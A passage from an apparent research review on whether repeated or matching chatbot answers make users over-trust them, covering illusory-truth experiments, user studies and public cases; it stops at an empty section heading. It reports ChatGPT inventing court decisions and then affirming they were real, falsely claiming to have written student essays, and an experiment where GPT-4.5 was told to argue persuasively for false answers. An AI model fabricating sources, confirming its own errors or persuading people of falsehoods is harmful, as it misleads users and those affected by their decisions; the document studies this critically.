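In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues suspected that participants had not seen enough articles to notice the difference. They showed people social media posts about experts' views on genetically modified crops. Everyone first saw one post in favour of the crops and one against, then three sets of three posts in favour. For one group, each of these nine posts cited a different expert, while for the other, all nine cited the expert from the first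 favourable post. Participants rated how much they agreed that the crops were a good idea after the opening pair and after each set.

After the first set, confidence had risen by similar amounts in both groups. It then kept rising in the group with different experts but levelled off in the group with one expert. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with posts against the crops. The final analyses included 132 participants in the first experiment and 146 in the second.

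The first increase in confidence matters as much as the later levelling off. In the group with one expert, the first set contained no new expert, so it should have added very little to what participants already knew. Yet participants became more confident before they stopped responding to the repetition. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question three or four times and then stops might also make the mistake of becoming more confident because of answers that add little.

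The experiment also made it relatively easy to notice that the posts came from the same expert. All the posts addressed one question, each showed the expert's name, and participants gave their ratings as they went along. In Pillai and Fazio's experiments, by contrast, the repeated headlines appeared among many others, and participants later had to rate them without seeing who had shared them. Connor Desai and colleagues also excluded people whose memory of the experts or posts was clearly wrong, which removed about 12% of the one-expert group in the first experiment and 8% in the second. The remaining participants were probably better than average at noticing the repetition.

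People often recognise the value of independent experts when asked, but this is evidently not enough to make them apply the principle when judging claims. Connor Desai and colleagues used two language models to sort participants' written comments, and most participants who expressed a preference said that different experts would be more convincing. Yet Connor Desai and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alister and colleagues in which only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent experts when judging claims.

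The illusion can matter outside the laboratory because many seemingly separate sources can depend on one. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a study of 45 blogs that rejected climate science. Of these, 80% relied on a single blog about polar bears. Its operator had done no original research on the subject.

### When it is rational to believe repeated claims

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that believing repeated statements is usually a sensible habit. They mathematically modeled a source that makes a series of statements, some true and some false, and concluded that repetition should increase belief if the source is credible but sometimes makes mistakes. If the source never made mistakes, hearing a statement once would be enough. If it usually said false things, repetition should increase belief less or even lower it.

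As a simplified example, suppose a source chooses each statement independently and is three times as likely to choose any particular true statement as any particular false one. Each time a statement comes up, the odds that it is true triple. A claim that starts with a probability of 50% rises to 75% after one hearing, 90% after two and 96% after three. If the source favoured false statements to the same degree, the probability would fall to 25%, 10% and 4%.

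The gains in the example shrink with each repetition, as they did in Hassan and Barber's experiments. An unlikely claim can also gain more than a likely one. One hearing would raise a claim from 20% to 43%, a gain of 23 points, but another from 80% to 92%, a gain of only 12. Orchinik and colleagues say their model accounts for both patterns, which earlier researchers had observed.

They then tested whether people respond to the credibility of the source. In an experiment, 4,966 participants each saw 16 news headlines, of which either 12 or 4 were true. Participants later rated their belief in some of these headlines and in new ones on a 100-point scale. Repetition increased belief by an average of 0.8 to 3.8 points, depending on which headlines the researchers counted. The effect was 0.75 to 2.3 points larger among people who had seen mostly true headlines than among those who had seen mostly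 false ones.

A second experiment, with 2,484 participants, used true and false statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The researchers asked participants which of the two they trusted to tell the truth on important issues. Trust in the speaker predicted the size of the repetition effect better than how plausible, familiar, interesting or surprising the statements were.

Bell and colleagues found no such adjustment. Varying the share of advertising among the product claims between 20% and 60% made no significant difference to the effect of repetition. But advertising can be true, so their participants had less reason to distrust a familiar claim than people who had just seen 16 headlines, 12 of them false. The difference Orchinik and colleagues found was also small, and their first experiment was more than nine times as large as either of Bell's.

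The rational account and the fluency account are compatible. People may respond to a feeling of fluency, and they may have learned to do so because most everyday sources are credible. A habit that is rational in general can still mislead in a particular setting. In Hasher's experiment, statements reappeared because the experimenters had put them on the list, so the repetition gave participants no reason to believe them. Orchinik and colleagues acknowledge that repetition in a laboratory may differ from repetition in ordinary life.

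The simplified example assumes that the source chooses each statement independently, which is an important assumption for language models. The odds triple with each repetition because a false statement is unlikely to recur by chance. A model that has learned an error will keep producing it, so the odds rise far less, as the earlier calculation with dependent reports showed. A user could be right to consider a model credible overall and still give its repeated answers too much weight.

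### Consistency in testimony

Judges, jurors and police officers face a similar problem when a witness repeats a story. People often take consistency as a sign of accuracy. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses, including Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell in a 2009 review, consider it a weaker sign than the law tends to assume. If a witness first says that a car was blue and later says it was green, at least one of the statements is wrong, but the change is little evidence of whether the witness is right about the driver's beard. A consistent account does not show that the colour is right either, because a witness who misperceived it may keep remembering the wrong colour.

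Consistency is also a doubtful way to identify liars. The psychologists Granhag and Strömwall proposed that liars try to repeat what they said before, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time, which can add, drop or change details. If they are right, honest accounts may be no more consistent than false ones, and an interviewer who relies on consistency could distrust an honest person.

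Unlike the rehearsing liar, a language model in a new conversation with memory off has no earlier answer to repeat. The comparison fits better when a user asks a second question in the same conversation, where the first answer is still visible to the model. Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's tendency to keep its visible answers. The result resembles that of the liar's strategy, although nothing in their experiment suggests an intention to deceive. A model that gives the same wrong date in separate conversations is more like an honest witness with a mistaken memory.

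### Asking again on purpose

In most of these experiments, people came across repeated statements while rating how interesting some trivia was or reading a list of headlines. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question again chooses to do so, usually to find out whether the answer is right, and this changes what we can predict from the experiments.

Intending to check an answer could protect the user from the illusory truth effect. Bell and colleagues eliminated the effect by having people judge each claim when they first saw it, and a sceptical user does something similar. But the participants had to judge each claim individually, whereas a user who only waits to see whether the model gives the same date again may never consider whether the date is plausible. Even if the user does consider it, the date could seem truer a week later, once the original doubt has faded.

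Knowing that all the answers come from one model may also help, but less than one might expect. A user who compares five replies side by side is in much the same position as the participants who saw one expert cited repeatedly, and those participants became more confident before they started to discount the repetition. Over time, the user may also remember the answer better than its source. Pillai and Fazio's participants remembered nearly two sources when there had been only one, even though they had viewed the headlines in the same sitting.

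A user who checks an answer by asking again may reason that a model that was guessing would have changed its answer. This inference is partly correct, since for many models and subjects, the answers that a model repeats are right more often than others. Fluency could then raise the user's belief further without adding any evidence. The illusory truth experiments were not designed to measure the effect of the inference, so we cannot use the *g* of 0.37 to predict how much more a user will believe an answer after asking for it five times.

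Users are also unlikely to notice how much the feeling contributes. *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* (Mattavelli, Bena and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with 463 participants. Participants expected repetition to affect truth judgments less than it does, and they underestimated its influence on themselves more than its influence on others. Someone who is sure that the repeated answers persuaded them only as evidence may therefore be wrong about why they are confident.

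## Experiments with users who see consistent or conflicting AI answers

The experiments on repeated claims mostly used trivia, headlines and eyewitness reports, so they only suggest how people respond to a language model that repeats itself. Several research teams have shown people AI answers and recorded whether people accepted them, but only some compared several responses to the same question. Others studied responses that contradicted themselves, or assistants that gave wrong advice on several questions in a row.

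### One, two or three passages

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) came closest to studying a user who asks the same question again. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants first answered from their own knowledge, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo and answered again. Only about 20% of people in a pilot gave the right answer, the United Kingdom.

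The researchers made the passages from two ChatGPT responses, one naming the United Kingdom and one naming Germany. They edited the supporting details to fit each answer and had ChatGPT paraphrase both passages. Someone who read three passages for Germany therefore saw the same answer and reasons in three wordings. A user sees something similar when a model strongly favours one answer.

Among participants whose first answer differed from the one in the passages, Lee and colleagues then counted how many switched to the passages' answer. When three passages conflicted, the researchers treated the answer given in two of them as the passages' answer.

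| Passages shown | Switched to the passages' wrong answer | Switched to the passages' right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 3 | 11 of 12 |
| Two that agree | 7 of 7 | 14 of 14 |
| Three that agree | 8 of 9 | 11 of 12 |
| Three that conflict | 11 of 16 | 27 of 38 |

When every passage named the wrong country, 18 of the 19 participants who had first answered correctly switched to Germany. This doesn't show that repetition persuaded them, because all three who had read only one passage switched, as did 15 of the 16 who saw the wrong answer repeated.

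Across both columns, 14 of 15 participants switched after one passage, 21 of 21 after two matching passages and 19 of 21 after three. Because nearly everyone switched after one passage, repetition could hardly increase the share, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether agreement makes an answer more convincing.

People seem to have been less likely to follow the assistant when its answers conflicted. Among those who read three passages, 38 of the 54 who saw a two-to-one split followed the majority, compared with 19 of the 21 who saw three matching passages. By an exact test on these counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Loss of trust in the assistant may not fully explain the gap, because the minority passage supported the answer of the 16 participants who had first answered correctly, which gave them another reason to keep it.

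Conflicting passages helped participants keep some right answers but also led them to keep some wrong ones. When most of the passages were wrong, five of the 16 participants kept their correct answer. When most were right, 11 of 38 did not adopt the correct answer, compared with two of 38 when all the passages were right.

Some participants treated the passages as votes. One wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages." But in the earlier worked example, the majority in a two-to-one split is right only half the time.

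### Belief, comprehension and trust in the assistant

The final answer is an imperfect measure of belief because it was also the first of three comprehension questions about the passages. A participant who still thought that the United Kingdom had the most laureates might have answered "Germany" because the passages said so. Lee and colleagues marked this answer wrong even when every passage gave it. Participants' ratings of their confidence in their final answers would be more informative about belief, but the researchers did not use those ratings as an outcome.

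Participants rated how capable they thought the assistant was on a seven-point scale. Conflicting passages lowered this rating by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), after adjustment for the share of correct passages and other factors. Most participants who commented on a conflict took it as a sign that the assistant did not understand the information. Others thought its explanations were still logical.

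Reading conflicting passages also raised comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations after similar adjustments. Without the adjustments, scores were similar whether the passages were consistent or conflicting. Several participants wrote that the differences between passages had made them stop and think. The benefit was significant only for people who read two passages, and Lee and colleagues suggest that reading three was too demanding.

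In an analysis more relevant to repetition, they resampled their data to imitate assistants with accuracies from 50% to 98%. At 98% accuracy, at least 94% of the simulated readers of three passages must have seen three correct, matching ones. Even so, people who read two or three passages rated the assistant as less capable than those who read one did.

This is weak evidence against the idea that repetition makes an assistant seem more capable. It comes mainly from 18 people who read one correct passage, 18 who read two and 18 who read three. The researchers told everyone in the groups with several passages why there would be more than one, which may have made them more cautious before they read anything.

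Lee and colleagues recommend that services show one response when a model is more than about 90% accurate and two otherwise. The second response would help users notice an error only if it differed from the first. In the worked example, a second sample matches a wrong first answer 77% of the time, so users would see most of the model's errors twice. Seven participants first answered correctly and then read two matching wrong passages, and all seven changed to the wrong answer.

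### Asking ChatGPT again

In the Nobel experiment, the researchers chose the passages that people saw. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 16 participants question ChatGPT themselves while thinking aloud. Each participant had three tasks, such as finding out whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They then repeated the tasks using follow-up prompts, which could ask for sources, request a different explanation or challenge the earlier answer. They could open links ChatGPT provided but could not search the web themselves.

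Participants' confidence rose on 19 of the 47 repeated tasks, fell on eight and stayed the same on 20. They changed their answers on only three. Their reasons for higher confidence included getting the same answer from ChatGPT several times, checking sources and receiving more information. Their reasons for lower confidence included broken links and changes in ChatGPT's answers.

In these comments, some users say they count repetition in an answer's favour. Kim and colleagues list the reasons without counting how many people gave each. Participants often received new explanations or sources along with the repeated answer, so we cannot tell how much the repetition itself contributed.

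The first round also shows that some users need little repetition to accept an answer. ChatGPT's first response was wrong on 13 of the 48 tasks, and participants submitted its wrong answer on nine of them. Their confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 when they submitted a correct answer that ChatGPT had given. There are too few cases to read much into the small difference, but participants were no less confident in the wrong answers.

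Asking more than once sometimes exposed an error. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla had presented its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the change, asked about the individual facts in three more rounds, and reached the right answer. If ChatGPT had given the same wrong year each time, the participant would not have had this warning.

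Across both rounds, participants gave a correct answer 11 times when ChatGPT's was wrong. In seven of these cases, they had checked sources. In the other four, they had no sources and used different strategies, such as asking repeatedly about one piece of information.

### Contradictions within one response

Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw one response from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong. The researchers varied whether a response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

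Here "inconsistency" meant that statements within a single response could not all be true. One response included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. A careful reader could find this error without asking Theta anything else.

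Participants agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why each wrong answer was right, and three of the 12 explanations happened to contain contradictions, so participants may have had other reasons to doubt those three answers. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a participant who rejected every answer with a contradictory explanation would have rejected only wrong answers.

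Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2% for right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones. A chatbot usually explains its answer each time, so a user who gets the same answer five times may also read five explanations. If those explanations make the user more confident, it would be easy to mistake their effect for an effect of repetition.

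Links to sources had a different effect. When there was no explanation, adding them raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. Participants clicked a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI's answer was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the links might not explain the whole difference.

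In a follow-up experiment with 604 people, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*) used the same set of questions and wrote right and wrong responses, both with and without contradictions. One response said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there was completely banned.

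| Theta's response | Participants who gave the same answer |
|---|---|
| No contradiction | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | 62.3% |
| Right answer | 70.7% |
| Wrong answer | 79.7% |

Contradictions lowered agreement by about 23 percentage points. Agreement was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot answered incorrectly, so the wrong answers may have fitted what participants already believed. The result therefore does not show that people can never tell right answers from wrong ones.

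Participants may have responded so strongly to contradictions because they could spot them by reading carefully, without the subject knowledge usually needed to recognise a wrong answer. But half of the contradictory responses in this experiment gave the right answer, so distrusting them did not help participants choose correctly overall. In ordinary use, the value of a contradiction as a warning depends on how often contradictions accompany wrong answers.

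Before or after the questions, participants also reported which mental capacities they thought language models had. Some had watched a short video that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. The choice of video did not significantly affect overall agreement with Theta. But among people who had seen the machine video, agreement with contradictory responses fell to 57.1%, so thinking of a model as a machine may make users slightly more alert to such errors.

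These results do not show how users respond to agreement between samples. Chen's experiment compared contradictory responses with single coherent ones, which are what users normally get the first time they ask. A model can give a different answer in each of five conversations without contradicting itself in any of them, or give the same wrong answer all five times with a coherent explanation each time.

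### When two replies count as the same

Users must recognise that two replies say the same thing before the repetition can impress them. Researchers who study consistency usually use software to make this judgment. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such software matches people's judgments.

Researchers gave 100 prompts to three small open models and drew ten responses to each prompt. Half of the prompts were questions about short stories, and the other half came from real conversations with chatbots. The ten responses to each prompt formed 45 pairs, for a total of 4,500, although many were duplicates. The researchers recruited 2,976 people, who each rated five pairs for similarity in meaning on a six-point scale.

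The researchers scored each pair of responses by dropping the highest and lowest ratings and averaging the rest. If five people gave ratings of 1, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the score would be (4 + 4 + 5) / 3, or about 4.3. A response's consistency was its average score with the other nine responses, and a prompt's consistency was the average consistency of its ten responses.

Wu and colleagues compared these scores with several automated measures, including counts of shared words, comparisons of meaning, and semantic entropy. None matched the human ratings very closely, and the measures did less well on the prompts from real conversations than on the story questions. A combination of scores based on the model's token probabilities did as well as the best of the other measures and needed only one response.

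This mismatch limits what users can conclude from the measurements described earlier. Xiao and colleagues, for example, mostly judged similarity by shared words. A user comparing replies by eye may treat two answers as the same when a word-based score rates them as different, or the reverse. The AUROC figures for automated scores may therefore overstate or understate how well the user's own comparisons would perform.

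Wu and colleagues treat consistency as separate from accuracy. Their participants rated similarity, not trust, and each of the five pairs of responses came from a different prompt. No participant saw all ten responses to a question, so the experiment cannot show whether a set of matching responses would have made the answer more believable.

### Learning whether an assistant is right

Users could learn how reliable a model's answers are by finding out which ones were correct. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people learn this. The assistants were "consistently wrong" in that they argued for wrong answers to a series of different questions. They did not answer the same question in several separate conversations.

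In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on science, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, even a false one. During the first four conversations, the assistant was right every time for one group, half the time for another and never for the rest. After each conversation, participants answered the question again and learned the correct answer.

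The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer when it disagreed with their own.

| Assistant's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Final conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Feedback changed how often participants accepted the assistant's answers within four conversations, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis of small groups. The assistant disagreed with each participant in only two of the first four conversations, so the figures for the first and fourth conversations are each based on about 20 people. The rise from 80% to 95% is therefore a difference of about three people.

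The assistant that had always been wrong regained influence in the final conversation, probably because participants were much less confident about that question. The researchers had chosen questions on which participants' confidence averaged 91% for the first four conversations, and one on which it averaged only 21% for the last. Even after four errors in a row, the assistant could change the minds of most people who were unsure.

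By then, participants had noticed that this assistant was often wrong. They rated it as less reliable than the others and estimated that it made incorrect statements more often. They were about equally likely to think it had made mistakes as to think someone had told it to mislead them. Noticing the errors did not fully protect them from being misled. As a group, they were no more accurate after the final conversation (47% correct) than before it (51%).

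Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiment without feedback. In their summary of all four experiments, they report that with feedback, participants trusted helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, participants trusted helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. They conclude that an assistant's past accuracy affected its persuasiveness only when participants learned the correct answers.

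Asking again gives users no feedback on whether the model's answers are correct, so a user could ask every question five times for a year and never learn how often matching answers were wrong.

Another of their experiments compared full conversations with a single line stating the assistant's answer. The conversations were much more persuasive. Repetition might have contributed, because the assistant could restate its position in several messages. But it could also add arguments, respond to objections and flatter the participant, and the experiment did not separate these influences.

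Unlike ordinary chatbots, the assistants were also instructed to defend an assigned answer. An ordinary chatbot might give up a wrong answer when a user objects, as Gemma often did when it received opposing advice. The persuasion rates therefore measure how often a model can persuade users when it argues for one side, and may be higher than in everyday use.

### Comparing one answer with several matching ones

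None of these experiments measures how much more people believe an answer after a model has repeated it. Lee and colleagues could have measured this, because some of their participants read one passage and others read two or three that agreed. But they used a single question, had 18 people in each group and did not compare participants' confidence in the final answer. Nearly everyone followed the first passage, which hid any further effect.

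A more informative experiment would show some people one response and others three or five matching responses from separate conversations. Some answers would be right and others wrong. Participants would then rate how likely the answer was to be correct, from 0% to 100%. This scale could reveal a small rise in belief that a count of accepted answers would miss. The researchers would also need questions that left people fairly unsure after a single response.

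Participants may be right to believe an answer more when it is repeated, because matching answers are often more accurate than single ones. To judge how much belief should rise, the researchers would first have to measure the accuracy of single and matching answers for the model and questions they use. In the worked example, accuracy rises from 72.5% for one answer to 79.4% for five matching ones, so belief should rise by about seven points. A rise of 20 points would mean that participants gave repetition too much weight, and no rise would mean that they ignored useful evidence.

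For this comparison to be fair, right and wrong answers would have to appear about as often as the model produces them. If half of the repeated answers were wrong, as half of Theta's responses were, participants could learn during the experiment that repetition was weak evidence that an answer was right. The researchers could avoid this by giving each participant only one question or withholding feedback.

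These experiments would also need to separate the effect of repetition from other differences between the groups. Five responses contain more text than one and may include new details. Researchers could show only the bare answers, such as five replies that each give the same date, or give a comparison group a single response that contains all the details from the five. They could also tell another group that all the replies came from the same model, to test whether people discount the repetition when they know its source.

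Some participants should repeat the question themselves, since people who ask again on purpose may see a matching reply as the result of a test. Asking participants to rate their belief again a week later could show whether familiarity raises it further.

The groups would have to be much larger than those in the Nobel experiment. If belief ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual significance level. With 18 people per group, as in Lee's experiment, the difference would have to be about 23 points for the same chance of detection.

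## Interviews, chat logs and documented cases

Some users have explained in interviews what they conclude when a model repeats an answer. For *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) interviewed 19 people at one university, most of them master's or doctoral students. Each participant spent about an hour on a single question: who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, which of three people has an elder brother, or how a senior engineer can best balance work and life.

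Participants first gave their own answer, then read a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted in colour. Half began with the single answer and half with the sets of ten. The researchers generated the answers at temperature 1 and told participants to imagine asking the model the same question on ten separate occasions. After each reading, participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed.

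The questionnaires showed no significant difference between one answer and ten. With only 19 people, they could have missed a moderate effect. The ten answers agreed on some questions and conflicted on others, so higher trust on one set of questions could also have cancelled out lower trust on the other.

### What participants read into matching answers

The clearest comments came from the five people who had the Jupiter question, where the main answer stayed the same but the explanations differed. One participant said they would trust a main answer that never changed: "I wouldn't even check Google." Another took the repetition to mean that the model was "very confident in its answers" and might be using "a reliable source or database". A participant with the lightbulb question liked having ten answers because they gave "a little bit more confirmation".

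The inference about confidence was partly justified. At temperature 1, a model that assigns an answer a probability of 0.8 has about an 11% chance of giving it ten times in a row, compared with 90% for a probability of 0.99. Ten matching answers about Jupiter were therefore fair evidence that the model assigned this answer a high probability. Users of ordinary chatbots usually don't know the temperature, so they can't be as sure.

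The inference about a reliable source is much less well supported, because a model can repeat an answer without looking anything up. The ten answers also provided little confirmation, since they all depended on the same training.

Jupiter is denser than Saturn, so the repetition misled nobody. The puzzle about the elder brother shows how the same reasoning could have failed. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so her brother must be younger. Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs, so the answer is Clarissa. But of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira. Two of these eight reach Clarissa by the end, and others contradict themselves. A participant who compared only the opening sentences would have seen eight of the ten give the wrong answer.

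Several participants noticed the conflicts. One said a single answer would have been easier to trust, but getting a bunch of different ones suggested the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another called some of the answers "plainly incorrect" but still felt a little more confident in the model's reasoning because the answers had a similar format, though consistent formatting has little to do with whether answers are right.

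### Variety as a sign of knowledge

Some participants trusted the model more because its answers varied. One participant with the lightbulb question thought the different answers supplied more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not", and called the system "really knowledgeable". Another, who had asked for advice on work and life, thought ten answers showed more knowledge than one and was more inclined to trust them because at least one would contain something to agree with. The variation also made the model seem more human to this participant, since a person answering the same question ten times would vary the details too.

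Variety and agreement can both be good signs if the answers name the same inventor and add different true details. The participant who called the system knowledgeable also said that frequent disagreement about a rare topic would lower their trust. But a user who trusts an answer more both when the replies match and when they conflict isn't testing it, because if one result of a test should raise belief, the other should lower it, as the earlier worked example showed.

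The interviews show that people make these inferences but not how common they are, because Swoopes and colleagues do not count how many participants made each one. The interviewers also asked directly what had raised or lowered participants' trust, which may have led some to make judgments they would not have made otherwise. Most participants came from computer science programmes, and people who know less about language models might reason differently.

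### Users who question answers in real conversations

Records of real conversations avoid an interview's artificial setting. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each followed by another user message. The answers came from 98,007 conversations in two collections, ShareChat and WildChat. ShareChat contains conversations that users made public, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to their collection.

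A language model sorted the users' messages into four categories:

- *Accepting*: the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- *Checking*: the user asks for evidence or confirmation, for example with "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- *Challenging*: the user disputes the answer or proposes a different one.
- *Not qualifying*: the answer contains nothing to check, or the user's message does not clearly respond to it.

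With the last category excluded, users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, they did so for about 71% or more. Conversations that opened with a request for technical help or information were more than twice as likely to be in this top tenth as those that opened with a writing task.

Biswas and Lin count "Are you sure?" as checking, but they have no category for asking the same question again. The closest evidence in this research is what users wrote after the chatbot responded to a check.

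| User's message | Next message accepts | Next message checks | Next message challenges | Next message does not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Checking | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Challenging | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |

Users were about 14 percentage points more likely to check after an earlier check than after accepting an answer. When the researchers shuffled the messages within each conversation, about 11 of these points remained. Most of the difference therefore comes from some conversations containing a lot of checking throughout, and only a little from one check leading to the next.

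After a check, users accepted the chatbot's response in 43.8% of the next messages. Some of these users may have received a source or a correction, and others may have received only the same claim again. The categories do not separate these cases, so we cannot tell how often a repeated claim was enough to end the questioning.

We can learn even less about belief from the records. A user who looked up the answer elsewhere before carrying on counts as accepting it, and so does a user who never doubted it. The researchers included an answer only if the user wrote another message, so someone who reads an answer and closes the chat does not appear. This excludes many of the most relevant users, since someone convinced by a second matching answer may have no reason to write again. The researchers also treat two conversations as unrelated when a user asks the same question in both.

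The labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many checks the language model missed.

Biswas and Lin also offer a possible reason why users imagine a good source behind an answer. About 32% of the qualifying chatbot answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, while only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because a reviewer agreed with only about two thirds of a small sample of these detections. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw on screen. Still, a user who reads "research suggests" in five replies could easily come to believe that a source exists without seeing one.

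### How cases become public

In each of the three cases below, ChatGPT told a user something more than once, and people outside the conversation later examined what it had said. The cases prove that some users rely on a chatbot's confirmation of its own claims, and they show the harm this mistake can cause. They cannot show how often it happens, because each case became public only after something had gone wrong. A court ordered two lawyers to explain themselves, an instructor's email spread on Reddit, and reporters contacted a man after he commented on Reddit about his experience.

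News reports don't cover people who ask a model twice and get the right answer both times. Researchers therefore can't calculate an error rate from these reports, because they would need to know how many people relied on repeated answers in total, including those for whom it went well.

### A lawyer asks whether a case is real

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer at Mata's firm, used ChatGPT to look for court decisions that would help Mata. On March 1, 2023, his colleague Peter LoDuca filed the resulting document, which cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

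The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes in detail what Schwartz knew. Schwartz had not used ChatGPT before and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He tried and failed to find the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, he thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere." He supposed that the decision might be unpublished or hard to access. Like the participant who imagined a reliable database, he assumed the answer came from a source he could not see. He had also found two of ChatGPT's cases in a legal database, which may have made the others more believable.

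Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". According to the replies, the cases were real, and he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The second question refers to cases that ChatGPT had already provided, so he probably asked it in the conversation that contained them. Because a model tends to confirm answers that appear earlier in the conversation, these replies were weaker evidence than answers from new conversations would have been.

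Schwartz gave two accounts of what he concluded from the replies. In an affidavit of May 25, he presented them as assurances that had misled him. In a declaration of June 6, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in early May. He said he already strongly suspected by then that *Varghese* was fake, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. If the second account is true, the replies did not deceive him. Castel called the accounts contradictory and treated them as evidence of bad faith.

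The case is therefore doubtful evidence that ChatGPT's confirmation persuaded Schwartz. There is better evidence that he made a related mistake, continuing to treat the invented decision as real after he failed to find it himself.

The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* settled the matter by confirming that the decision was not genuine. Its docket number belonged to a different case. The lawyers eventually acknowledged that ChatGPT had invented six decisions.

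Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Avianca had spent time and money exposing the fakes, and the court had lost time too. Castel sanctioned the lawyers for acting in bad faith, which included standing by the fake cases after others had failed to find them. He wrote that matters would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca first raised it.

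### Two tests of every essay

In May 2023, Jared Mumm, who taught agriculture at Texas A&M University-Commerce, told his students that he had pasted their final assignments into ChatGPT to check whether it had written them. NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023) reports that he tested each paper twice and that ChatGPT responded that it had written every one. A Rolling Stone article in the AI Incident Database also mentions two tests. Mumm gave the whole class a grade of "X", meaning incomplete, and offered a makeup assignment. According to Inside Higher Ed, students he judged guilty would receive a zero.

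Mumm evidently concluded that his students had used ChatGPT, but the reports do not establish how much the second test added to his certainty or whether he ran it in a new conversation. In his email, as quoted in Business Insider's *A Texas professor failed more than half of his class*, he says only that he pasted the work "in this account". If ChatGPT's first answer was still in the conversation, the second was partly a response to it.

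He would have learned little even from two separate conversations. ChatGPT could not search other people's conversations for the essays, and The Independent's *Texas professor misuses ChatGPT and fails most of class for AI plagiarism* notes that OpenAI and outside observers had warned that it was not fully reliable at recognising AI writing. Suppose ChatGPT answers "yes" for 95% of the essays it wrote and also for 95% of those students wrote. It would then answer "yes" in both conversations about 90% of the time for either kind of essay, so two "yes" answers would not change the odds that a student had cheated.

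Mumm should have become suspicious of the method when ChatGPT's answers credited it with writing every paper. He could have tested the method on a few essays from before ChatGPT existed. If the answers had credited ChatGPT with those too, he would have known that its answers about his students' work were very weak evidence of who wrote it.

Texas A&M University-Commerce said in a statement that several students had been "exonerated" and that one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course. Several others chose to write a new assignment. So ChatGPT's answers were wrong about some students and may have been right about at least one. The university did not explain in the statement how it or Mumm cleared the students. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) reports that students protested and that Mumm later reversed his position.

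The students were accused of cheating, and their grades were delayed just before graduation. Some reports made the harm sound greater. Business Insider wrote that Mumm had failed more than half the class and that the university had withheld diplomas, but the university said that no student had failed or missed graduation because of the dispute.

### More than 50 requests for a reality check

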